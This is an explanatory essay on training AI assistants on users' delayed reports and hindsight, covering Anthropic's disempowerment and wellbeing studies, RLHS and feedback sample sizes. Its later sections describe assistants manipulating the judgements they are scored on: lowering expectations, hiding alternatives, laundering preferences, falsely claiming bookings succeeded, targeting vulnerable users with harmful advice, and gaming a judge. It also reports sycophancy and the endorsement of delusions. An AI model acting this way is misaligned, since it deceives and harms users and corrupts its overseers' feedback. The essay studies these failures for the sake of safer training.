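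| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe case | Rate of severe potential | Thumbs-up rate where there was potential | Thumbs-up rate where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
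| Action | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases are rare, though a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's view of reality. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

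These rates are more useful for comparing subjects than as exact counts. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of people's ratings. But the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

The thumbs-up rates in the table come from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Users were more likely than average to press thumbs-up in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They typically asked Claude "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" without being tricked into it, and accepted the answer with little resistance.

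The ratings were lower where the transcript contained signs that a user had acted against her values or adopted a moral judgement that was not her own. These ratings don't quite show that people change their minds after acting on the advice, because the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, such as a user writing that she should have trusted her intuition. People who say they regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly, and someone who sent Claude's message and was delighted with the result would not have been in the group. The low ratings do show that a thumbs-down can indicate regret when a user returns to the same conversation after seeing the outcome, but most people probably don't return, so the company would miss most of their regret.

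Distorted beliefs were the exception, because people who had apparently adopted a false belief, and in some cases acted on it, continued to rate their conversations favourably. Some had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of them said they still believed the theories and expressed no regret. Waiting before asking for a rating helps only if the person discovers the mistake in the meantime. Dana found out the next morning how her partner had taken the message, but someone who wrongly believes that her neighbours are spying on her may never get such clear feedback. A system that learns to influence the judgements it is scored on could therefore exploit false beliefs.

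This kind of data covers only conversations that users chose to rate, which makes trends hard to interpret. Disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations during 2025, especially after May. Claude may have become worse in this respect, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The rate could also have risen because Claude made fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people submitted ratings to complain about them. For example, if 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering, the rate is 2%. If 400 complaints about simple mistakes then disappear, the same 20 conversations are 3.3% of the remaining 600.

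The effect of such ratings also depends on how a company trains on them. Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to pick the best of several answers. Picking from more answers gave the reward model's preferences more influence, but the share of disempowering replies hardly changed. The reward model thus neither favored such replies, as users apparently did, nor penalized them. However, the prompts were artificial and the AI that graded the replies was inconsistent, so a weak preference in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

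### Deliberate use and wellbeing

Thumbs ratings come from a single conversation, whereas surveys can measure how people's lives are going. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) found that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports that the company surveyed 2,192 users in March, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers with records of their use. Participants rated their life satisfaction, their relationships, how capable they felt and how well they knew themselves.

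Anthropic also measured what it called intentionality, or whether people used AI deliberately and felt in control of their use. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, gives more of the figures. People who scored higher on intentionality did better on all four measures of wellbeing, and the strongest correlation was 0.36, with self-knowledge. Minutes of use, active days and number of conversations had no clear relationship with wellbeing. More than a third of users said they sometimes turned to AI out of habit when they had no real need.

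This agrees with the studies of phone use, in which opening an app for a purpose mattered more than how long people stayed. It is also more evidence against using engagement to measure benefit, since a company could hardly have guessed who was doing well from the hours people spent with Claude alone.

The headline of Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026), a Spanish news report, goes further and presents the way people use AI as an influence on their wellbeing. The survey cannot establish this, because Anthropic did not assign people to use AI deliberately. Someone who is content and well organised will probably use most things deliberately, while someone who is depressed may find it harder to control her use of anything, in which case low wellbeing would lead to habitual use. Age could also explain part of the relationship, since older users had higher intentionality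 scores.

The measures of intentionality and self-knowledge also overlap. A person who says she knows herself well is likely to say she knows why she opened Claude. Both answers come from the same survey and depend on how she sees herself, so a flattering self-image would raise both. A correlation of 0.36 means that differences in intentionality account for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge, and some of that 13% may come from this overlap. Minutes and conversations were recorded rather than self-reported, so the overlap can't raise their correlation with self-knowledge, which puts amount of use at a disadvantage in the comparison.

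Time spent with Claude could still be harmful despite the lack of an overall relationship between time and happiness. Some people may spend two hours a day with Claude on work they enjoy, and others because they can't sleep. If the first group is happier than average and the second is less happy by the same amount, heavy users will be as happy on average as light users. Claude's records also leave out people's use of other assistants.

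The only significant change in wellbeing in the September follow-up was a fall in users' sense of their own capability, from 4.21 to 4.12. The fall was three times as large among people aged 18 to 24. A quarter of that group reported that some of their skills had declined, compared with 7% of those aged 45 and over. Huxiu notes that 80% of the people Anthropic interviewed about their skills said they had improved an old skill or learned a new one. These findings are compatible, since the same person may code better with Claude than before and feel less sure of managing without it.

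There was no comparison group of people who did not use AI, so the fall might have happened anyway. Young people may have felt less capable in September because they had just left university or were struggling to find a job. Also, 72% of the original participants did not take part in the follow-up, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject or worried about it. However, people in the ChatGPT deactivation trial felt more competent after giving up AI for two weeks, which is consistent with AI use causing the fall.

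Anthropic could learn more from the same data by checking whether people who used AI deliberately in March had gained more in wellbeing by September than people who were equally happy in March but used it out of habit. That would reduce the risk of mistaking an effect of wellbeing for its cause, though some other difference between the groups could still explain the result. It would be better to run an experiment in which a random half of users are asked to state what they want before each conversation, and then compare the two groups' wellbeing after six months. If deliberate use helps people, and the question makes their use more deliberate, the group that was asked should be better off, even if they talk to Claude less.

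## Training models on hindsight and delayed reports

The surveys used to train feeds ask people about a post moments after they have seen it. A developer who wants to train on later judgements has to wait for them or find a substitute. Liang and colleagues use simulated outcomes as a substitute in their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). A language model predicts what would happen after a conversation with a chatbot, and the rater sees this prediction before judging the chatbot.

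### Foresight value and hindsight value

The value of advice depends on what happens once the user acts on it. Liang and colleagues add up what she gains or loses at each later step:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the user's gain or loss at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The advice's foresight value is what the user expects U to be when she rates the advice on the spot, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. The hindsight value is the expected U according to a world model, which predicts outcomes and has not seen the conversation. In both cases, what she does next still depends on what the chatbot told her. Kim and colleagues make the related point that raters who judge unfinished work imagine how it will continue, and that their preference can reverse if they imagine it going badly.

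Suppose Dana wants a television with 8K resolution, and there is a 20% chance that a certain model has it. Buying a television with 8K is worth 1 to her, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0.

| What the chatbot tells her | Her belief that it has 8K | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true odds | 20% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
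| "It has 8K" | 95% | Buys it | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 |

Training on hindsight rewards the chatbot for telling the truth, whereas training on foresight rewards it for the false assurance. The world model does not have to be very accurate for this to work. If it put the chance at 40%, buying would be worth −0.20, which is still negative. But if it put the chance at 60%, buying would be worth 0.20, and the chatbot would learn to sell Dana the television, by lying if necessary. Hindsight removes the reward for raising her hopes, because nothing the chatbot tells her can change the television's predicted quality. However, it doesn't penalise a lie that leads to a purchase with a positive predicted value.

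It is easy to hide the conversation from the world model when the user is shopping, because a television's resolution is the same whatever the chatbot says about it. This would be much harder with Dana's angry message, because the model needs the draft to predict how her partner will reply, and a draft that persuades Dana might also bias that prediction.

The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. If the rater sees what happens up to step N, she could still miss up to γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice. With daily steps and γ = 0.9, she could miss up to 43% (0.9⁸) with a week of hindsight and about 4% with a month. If γ is 0.99, as it might be for someone who cares more about the future, she could still miss up to 73% with a month of hindsight.

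### Inside the simulated shop

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, each round of data collection had five steps:

1. A program picked a type of product, such as dishwashers, and made up three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the details, and the customer had to ask for them.
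2. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer with one firm requirement. It questioned the chatbot, then bought one of the options or nothing.
3. The same large model, now acting as the world model, revealed whether the purchase met the requirement.
4. The simulated customer went through this at two stores and chose the one with the better service.
5. The researchers trained the chatbot on about 10,000 of these choices, either through a reward model or directly.

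For comparison, they trained other chatbots the same way but without the third step, so the customer chose between the stores before learning anything about the purchase.

The researchers scored each purchase by its "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0 and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. After training on immediate choices, the chatbot built on Llama-2-7B got an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average utility was −0.71 because most customers bought something unsuitable. After training with hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility 0.18. When the researchers used the small chatbot's own model to predict outcomes instead of the larger one, utility was 0.12, so a weaker world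 model reduced utility only a little. The prediction task was easy, though, since the model only had to check a purchase against a list of features.

### What 200 shoppers thought afterwards

The researchers then tested two chatbots built on Llama-3-8B with 200 people recruited online. Each person received one of ten shopping scenarios with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and questioned one of the chatbots. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which the researchers used to measure regret.

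| | Trained on immediate choices | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The later ratings differ by about 0.79 standard deviations, which is far larger than any effect on wellbeing in the trials of social media or AI advice.

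Among people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have made better purchases. There was no detectable relationship among users of the chatbot trained on immediate approval. That training seems to have made immediate ratings uninformative, presumably because the chatbot had learned to earn a high rating whatever it was selling.

The study's "regret" is narrower than the feeling Zeelenberg describes. The researchers told people what they wanted and then whether they had got it, so the decision to return an unsuitable item followed almost automatically. Nobody had spent any money, and the task took about five minutes. The experiment is good evidence that people judge advice better once they know the relevant facts. It did not test judgements given after a week or a month, when memory and rationalisation have had time to affect them.

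The sample is also smaller than it looks. The researchers generated the chatbots' replies in advance, so people who asked the same chatbot the same question in the same scenario read the same answer. In effect, the study compared two chatbots on ten shopping problems. The chatbot trained with hindsight did better fairly consistently across the ten problems, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke.

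Both models that Liang and colleagues trained were small even by the standards of 2023 and 2024, when they were released. Larger models trained on immediate ratings may exaggerate in subtler ways than claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. Another language model acted as the judge during training, and there is little evidence that it judges as people would. In a separate check, its choice of store matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, but a judge that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would have about a 5% chance of matching all ten.

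Training in the shop had some effect on other tests. Llama-3-8B's average score on a set of tests for invented facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with hindsight, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate choices. A measure of how far its answers shifted to suit the user's preferences barely changed, from 0.685 to 0.667.

### A dishwasher for $180 too much

Liang and colleagues report one failure that the customer would not have discovered, however long she waited. She needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the options had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 dishwasher met her requirement, and she bought it. Since it did have adjustable racks, she would have had no complaint.

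The researchers had trained this chatbot with "partial hindsight", in which customers learn only about the item they bought. They also tried "oracle hindsight", in which customers learn about every option and so would find out about the cheaper dishwasher. People almost never get oracle hindsight in real life. For example, Dana learns how her partner took the message she sent, but not how he would have taken a phone call.

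One response is to compute what the user lost instead of asking her. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) presents a method for recommending outings and trips that aims to limit the loss a person suffers when her choice turns out worse than an option she passed up. A shopping assistant could compute this loss from a list of prices. Advice about a quarrel has no such list, so someone would have to simulate how a conversation, such as a phone call, would have gone.

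### How well models simulate people and outcomes

Several 2026 papers have tested abilities that hindsight simulation relies on, with discouraging results. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026), language models acting as agents predicted the results of their possible actions before choosing one. This changed the three models' accuracy by −1.2, −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Their predictions of which objects an action would reveal scored between 0.16 and 0.18 on a measure where 1 means finding every object and inventing none. Simulating hindsight adds little to a rating if the simulation mostly repeats what the model already assumes.

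Simulated people can also be too sensible. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had models play students with a particular misconception, then gave them feedback. The models responded almost the same way whether the feedback addressed their misconception or a different one. They tended to drop the mistaken belief and solve the problem afresh. A model playing Dana on the night of the quarrel might likewise calm down at the first reasonable sentence, so the developer would not see how a bad draft affects someone who stays angry.

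*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users on real conversations, which should make them react more like real people, and tests them on 4,000 conversations in which users' reactions were mixed. But the reactions come from within the conversations, so the simulator learns immediate approval rather than what people thought a week later. To simulate Dana's regret, it would need examples of people's regret, which someone would have to collect.

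A model trained against a language-model judge may also find shortcuts. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that, during training, its model for simulating human behaviour inserted remarks into its dialogue claiming that its relationship score should be perfect. Where the judge deducted points for mistakes, the model gave short replies such as "I'm fine", which contain little to get wrong.

### Three ways to use real reports

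If simulation cannot yet replace users' own reports, developers need a way to turn those reports into rewards. Anderson and colleagues describe three methods, using the example of a user who keeps asking whether an ambiguous text message means a man likes her. The assistant always replies that he is probably just busy and that she shouldn't overthink it. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but after weeks of them she may have put off facing the obvious.

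The method that needs the fewest resources scores single replies for markers that psychologists associate with wellbeing. A reply might score well for helping a user live with uncertainty instead of resolving it too soon, or for comforting them without endorsing their interpretation. But a reply full of perspective-taking may irritate users without improving their wellbeing.

A more expensive method is to train a value model, which predicts from an unfinished conversation how the user will eventually judge it. The developer needs delayed reports from only some users to train the model and can then apply it to everyone, much as feeds do with predicted survey answers. Each reply is rewarded by how much it raises or lowers the prediction. Suppose the value model is applied to Dana's conversation about the angry message, where 1 means a good outcome and 0 means regret.

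| Point in time | Predicted chance that she will be glad | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft | 0.50 | – |
| After a mild draft | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| After a harsh draft | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| A week later, when she regrets it | 0 (actual outcome) | −0.30 |

The rewards add up to −0.50, the outcome minus the first prediction, because the predictions in between always cancel out. This technique, called potential-based reward shaping, therefore gives earlier feedback without changing which behaviour is best overall. If the assistant did something that made the value model too optimistic, it would lose the gain when the real outcome came in. It would keep the gain if the developer never collected the outcome and stopped at the last prediction, as would happen for most users. Anderson and colleagues also point out that shaping helps only with assigning credit. Someone still has to decide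 that being glad after a week is the right goal.

The most resource-intensive method compares whole conversations and rewards the kind that ended with less regret. The developer doesn't have to work out which reply was responsible, but can't have one rater compare two answers to the same prompt, as in ordinary RLHF. Each user lives through only one version of a conversation, so the developer has to compare it with someone else's. People who ask about restaurants will regret less than people who ask about divorce, whatever the assistant does, so the comparison is fair only between users with similar problems or between large groups whom the developer has randomly assigned to different assistants.

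Long conversations are also harder to evaluate automatically. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) cites a benchmark on which both reward models and language-model judges were much less accurate when comparing longer sequences. A reward model trained on whole conversations might therefore be least reliable for the weeks of reassurance that motivated the method.

### Finding the reply that mattered

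The value model is one answer to the credit-assignment problem, which also affects AI agents that perform long tasks. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) explains why a single final result is a noisy signal. A popular training method called GRPO runs a task several times, compares each result with the average, and gives every step in a run the same credit. As a result, nine good moves lose credit if a fatal mistake follows them, and an early mistake gains credit if the agent recovers from it.

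The errors cancel out over many runs, but the number of runs needed can be large. Suppose users are glad of half of all conversations, and one better reply would raise this to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer would need about 1,600 conversations with the better reply and 1,600 without it. The developer can't collect that many for Dana's fourth draft, because that situation occurs only once.

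Jiang and colleagues reduce the noise by pooling actions that mean the same thing. Their method converts each action and its context into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. After the runs finish, it gives more credit to actions that resemble those in successful runs more closely than those in runs generally. For example, "Who leads this country?" and "I'd like to know the name of this country's leader" would count as nearly the same action. Similarly, a developer could pool Dana's fourth draft with thousands of other harsh messages.

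The method was tested on tasks with a clear success or failure, not on people's regret. Agents can also attempt those tasks repeatedly from the same starting point. Users arrive with different problems, so a reply may resemble those in successful conversations only because it went to someone with an easier life. For example, "Have a lovely time!" would look like good advice because people tend to hear it when things are already going well.

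### How many answers a comparison needs

Before releasing a new version of an assistant, a developer might randomly give it to some users and compare their later reports with those of people who kept the old one. The number of answers needed from each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the versions, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of reaching it, and the 2 from the noise in both averages. The last column of the table shows how many people the developer would have to contact if 5% of them replied.

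| True difference | Answers needed per version | People to contact per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 SD, as in the shopping study | 25 | 500 |
| 0.06 SD, as from six weeks without Facebook | 4,400 | 88,000 |
| 0.006 SD, a tenth of that | 436,000 | 8.7 million |

The last row is probably the most realistic for an ordinary update, because an update affects users much less than quitting the assistant would. Only a few companies could contact more than 17 million people for one comparison, and even they could not do it for every update without pestering their users.

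The OpenAI and MIT trial of chatbots shows that even 981 participants can be too few to detect small effects reliably. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), the trial's updated report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on the outcomes it measured, which weakens its earlier indications that voice helped. Even a simple comparison of one half of the participants with the other would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least about 0.18 standard deviations.

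One way developers can reduce the number of participants they need is to ask people how they are before the trial as well as after it. In the study by Krueger and Schkade, women's feelings on two Wednesdays correlated at 0.64. If the two answers in a trial correlate as strongly, adjusting for the first removes 0.64², or 41%, of the variation in the second. The required number of participants then falls from 436,000 to about 257,000, although everyone has to answer twice.

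The other way is to ask about something closer to the conversation. If 10% of users regret acting on the old version's advice and 9% regret acting on the new version's, about 13,500 answers per version would be enough to detect the difference. Anderson and colleagues recommend that studies use standard wellbeing questionnaires alongside measures of the particular decision or behaviour. Given the sample sizes needed, the latter will probably detect most of the differences between versions.

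Collecting enough reports to train on is easier than showing that the training helped. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons for each task. A company that contacted a million users and heard from 5% would have 50,000 reports. These would be noisier than reports from a simulated shop, but there may be enough of them to train a value model. The company could then release a new version long before it had any evidence that people were better off.

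### The 95% who don't reply

A low response rate also leaves the true rate of regret uncertain. Suppose 5% of users reply, and 10% of those who reply regret the conversation. They make up 0.5% of all users. The true regret rate could be anywhere from 0.5%, if none of the users who didn't reply regret theirs, to 95.5%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is plausible, but contacting more people at the same response rate would not narrow the range.

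Comparing two versions removes the problem only if both lose the same kinds of people. Suppose 10% of users regret their conversations with the old version and 12% with the new one. With the old version, 5% of users reply whether or not they have regrets. The new version leaves people so fed up that only 3% of those with regrets reply, while everyone else still replies at 5%. The new version's reported regret rate is then

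(0.12 × 0.03) / (0.12 × 0.03 + 0.88 × 0.05) ≈ 7.6%

The worse version looks better, and a developer who trained on these reports would be rewarding the assistant for driving unhappy users away.

Interviews about feedback during conversations in *Feedback by Design* (2026) suggest that this can happen. Some users said they stop giving feedback if an AI "gets basic things wrong more than twice", and others rewrote their request because that was easier. This evidence comes from a handful of interviews. People with a serious grievance might instead be especially keen to answer a follow-up, so a developer cannot know the direction of the bias in advance.

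The company could estimate how much regret its ordinary reports miss by paying a small random sample of users enough that most of them reply. The deactivation trials show that people will answer for money, even day after day. If regret is 10% among the usual volunteers and 14% in the paid sample, the ordinary reports understate regret by about four percentage points. The company can then check whether the gap is the same for both versions.

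### Training on written principles

Developers can also avoid follow-ups by writing down how an assistant should treat people and training it to comply. Anthropic does this with Claude's constitution, which it uses in training to produce synthetic data and rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

Askell and Carlsmith judge a person's reliance on Claude by whether she would endorse it on reflection. Their judgment changes if she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is not in her interest. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. They also want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people visit because the friendship does them good and not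 out of compulsion.

Claude has to guess what the user would endorse, because nobody asks her, and during training another copy of the model may judge the guess. This avoids the problems of memory, low response rates and delay, and lets a developer score every reply immediately. But the score can be no better than the principles and the model's understanding of them. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution.

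Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes one use of the approach. The company took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. Users pushed back more often about relationships than about other subjects, and Claude was about twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did. Claude often had only one side of the story, and sometimes agreed that an absent partner was in the wrong.

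Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships that contained the same kinds of pressure, such as criticism of Claude's first assessment or a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two responses to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. To test the new models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as though the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it also improved on other subjects.

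Many things change between two versions of a model, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement. Automated graders produced most of the measurements, and people checked a small subset. A more important limitation for users is that the study does not follow them after the conversation ends. A reply that refuses to take Dana's side would count as an improvement even if she closed the app and sent a worse message of her own. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance, which would begin to fill this gap.

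Training on principles resembles the cheapest of the three methods that Anderson and colleagues describe, because in both, someone decides in advance which features of a reply are good for people. Delayed reports could test those decisions even if they aren't used for training. Anthropic could give a random half of consenting users a model with the extra training on relationships and the other half the same model without it, then ask both groups two weeks later whether they regretted what they did. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% in the share of users with regrets would take about 27,000 answers in total, which is few for a company with millions of users.

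Keeping the reports out of training and rewarding the assistant through a grader would also remove its incentive to talk Dana out of her regret. It would have that incentive if its reward depended on her answer next week.

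## How a trained system could manipulate the judgement it is scored on

If an assistant's reward depends on what users think of a conversation a week later, it can earn the reward by serving them well or by changing how they judge what happened. It can learn to do either without intending to deceive anyone. The delay lets Dana find out how her partner took the message, but the assistant can also influence her during that week.

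*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. An assistant that points out to Dana that it is midnight and she is tired has persuaded her to wait. If it invents a study showing that midnight messages end marriages, it has manipulated her, even though waiting was a good idea.

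### Four ways to win approval

An assistant can raise its score by lowering Dana's expectations. If she expects a weekend away to be an 8 out of 10 and it turns out to be a 6, she will be disappointed, but if the assistant has told her to expect a 4, she will be pleased with the same weekend and with the assistant that planned it. An honest warning has the same effect, so only someone who knows what the hotel is like can tell whether the assistant was candid or protecting its score.

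The system can also hide alternatives. People can't regret missing an option they never knew about, so the shopping assistant that sold a customer a dishwasher for $180 too much didn't risk a lower score when she later judged the purchase. In Dana's case, the assistant would only have to not mention that she could phone her partner.

When things go wrong, the assistant can supply a flattering explanation. Suppose Dana's partner has not replied by morning. The assistant tells her he is silent because he is finally thinking about what she said, and she reports she is glad she sent the message. People in the choice blindness experiments made up good reasons for choices they had never made, so people may also readily accept reasons that someone else offers.

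Finally, the assistant can change what the user values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, and she ends up eating badly and truly content. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system gradually turns its own objectives into its users' wishes. Of the four methods, this is the hardest to detect by asking the user, because Alice answers sincerely and may have all the facts.

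### Judging by the preferences a person ends up with

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat reflective endorsement as a condition that an AI system must meet:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end. D measures how dissatisfied she is with what happened, judging by those final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will accept. The formula leaves out the preferences she started with, so a system could meet the condition by changing θ_T. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other conditions, including limits on how far and how fast a system may shift people's preferences and a rule against making their factual beliefs less accurate.

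Carroll and colleagues analyse what happens when a system maximises a final judgement of this kind. In their model, θ is a person's state of mind, including her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. It determines how she rates each event, and the system's actions can change it. If θ_H is her state of mind after the last of H steps, the system maximises

R(step 1; θ_H) + R(step 2; θ_H) + … + R(step H; θ_H)

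where R is her rating of each step. Their example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him some would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would then want more. Before he changes, he rates each showing at −100, and afterwards he rates it at +100. Leaving him alone is worth 0.

| Whose rating counts | One showing | Three showings |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −300 |
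| Bob as he is at each step | −100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 | +300 |

A system that maximises Bob's final approval will convert him even if it has only one step to do so. Carroll and colleagues call this objective "carte blanche for influence incentives". They consider ordinary RLHF similar because raters compare answers after reading them, when the answers may already have influenced the raters.

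We can't tell from the ratings alone that converting Bob is wrong, because a child who hates piano lessons and grows up to love them could give the same ratings. Carroll and colleagues make this point with a different story that has the same mathematical structure, but in which the influence seems desirable.

An assistant could usually earn approval honestly too, so it matters whether manipulation would score higher. Suppose Dana will either learn to argue calmly, which she would rate 8 out of 10, or keep sending harsh messages, which she would rate 2. The assistant can coach her, which works half the time, or persuade her that harshness is a form of honesty. If it persuades her, she will keep sending harsh messages but rate that 7.

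| What the assistant does | Average rating by her present values | Average final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Coaches her | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 | 5 |
| Persuades her that harshness is honest | 2 | 7 |

Training on final ratings would favour persuasion, because coaching would have to succeed more than five times in six to beat it. If persuasion worked on only some people and the rest still rated their harsh messages 2, persuasion would have to work more than 60% of the time to beat coaching. It may not work that often, but an assistant that could tell who was easy to persuade would do best by persuading those people and coaching everyone else.

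### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) found that training can produce this kind of targeting. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They had other language models play its users and rate the conversations, and repeatedly trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

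In one setting, users asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight. Users could not see that the booking tool had failed, and they tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to claim that it had made the booking. It also learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

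In another setup, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who did had a good experience and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the harmful consequences, which made users much more likely to try it. Users gave these ratings after they had acted but before any harm had appeared, so the short delay made matters worse. The researchers concede that the setup is unrealistic because it assumes the harmful choice feels good.

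In therapy-like conversations, most simulated users gave good ratings for sound advice, but a minority rewarded the assistant for encouraging things like drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible or overdependent, but the result held without such hints. If 2% of users were like this, a company that read 100 random conversations would expect to find about two bad ones.

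Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after this training. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the training data. When the researchers had the assistant write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such an assistant could easily give the same justifications to a user who had begun to have doubts.

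The simulated users' ratings came from language models instructed by the researchers, so the results show that a system can learn to find and exploit users who reward bad advice, but not how common such users are. The researchers also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not significantly increase harm. It is therefore unknown how such a system would influence someone over months.

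Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in *PRISM-X*. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models without knowing which was which, then had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. Overall, the simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the real users did, but they predicted individual judgements poorly. Both groups preferred the models that the researchers had trained on people's earlier ratings, although this training had made those models more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user.

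Real people also rate AI favourably when it misleads them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. People whose AI argued for the theory found the AI more informative and came away trusting AI more. This agrees with the favourable ratings that Claude received from users who had adopted false beliefs. A later correction undid the harm, and instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theories.

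None of these experiments trained a model on what real users thought weeks later, so there is no direct evidence of how often such training would lead to manipulation.

### How easily AI changes people's minds

The more effective manipulation is, the more a system gains from it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Elite debaters, who had picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them, shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p, and AI raised it by about 21p.

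AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

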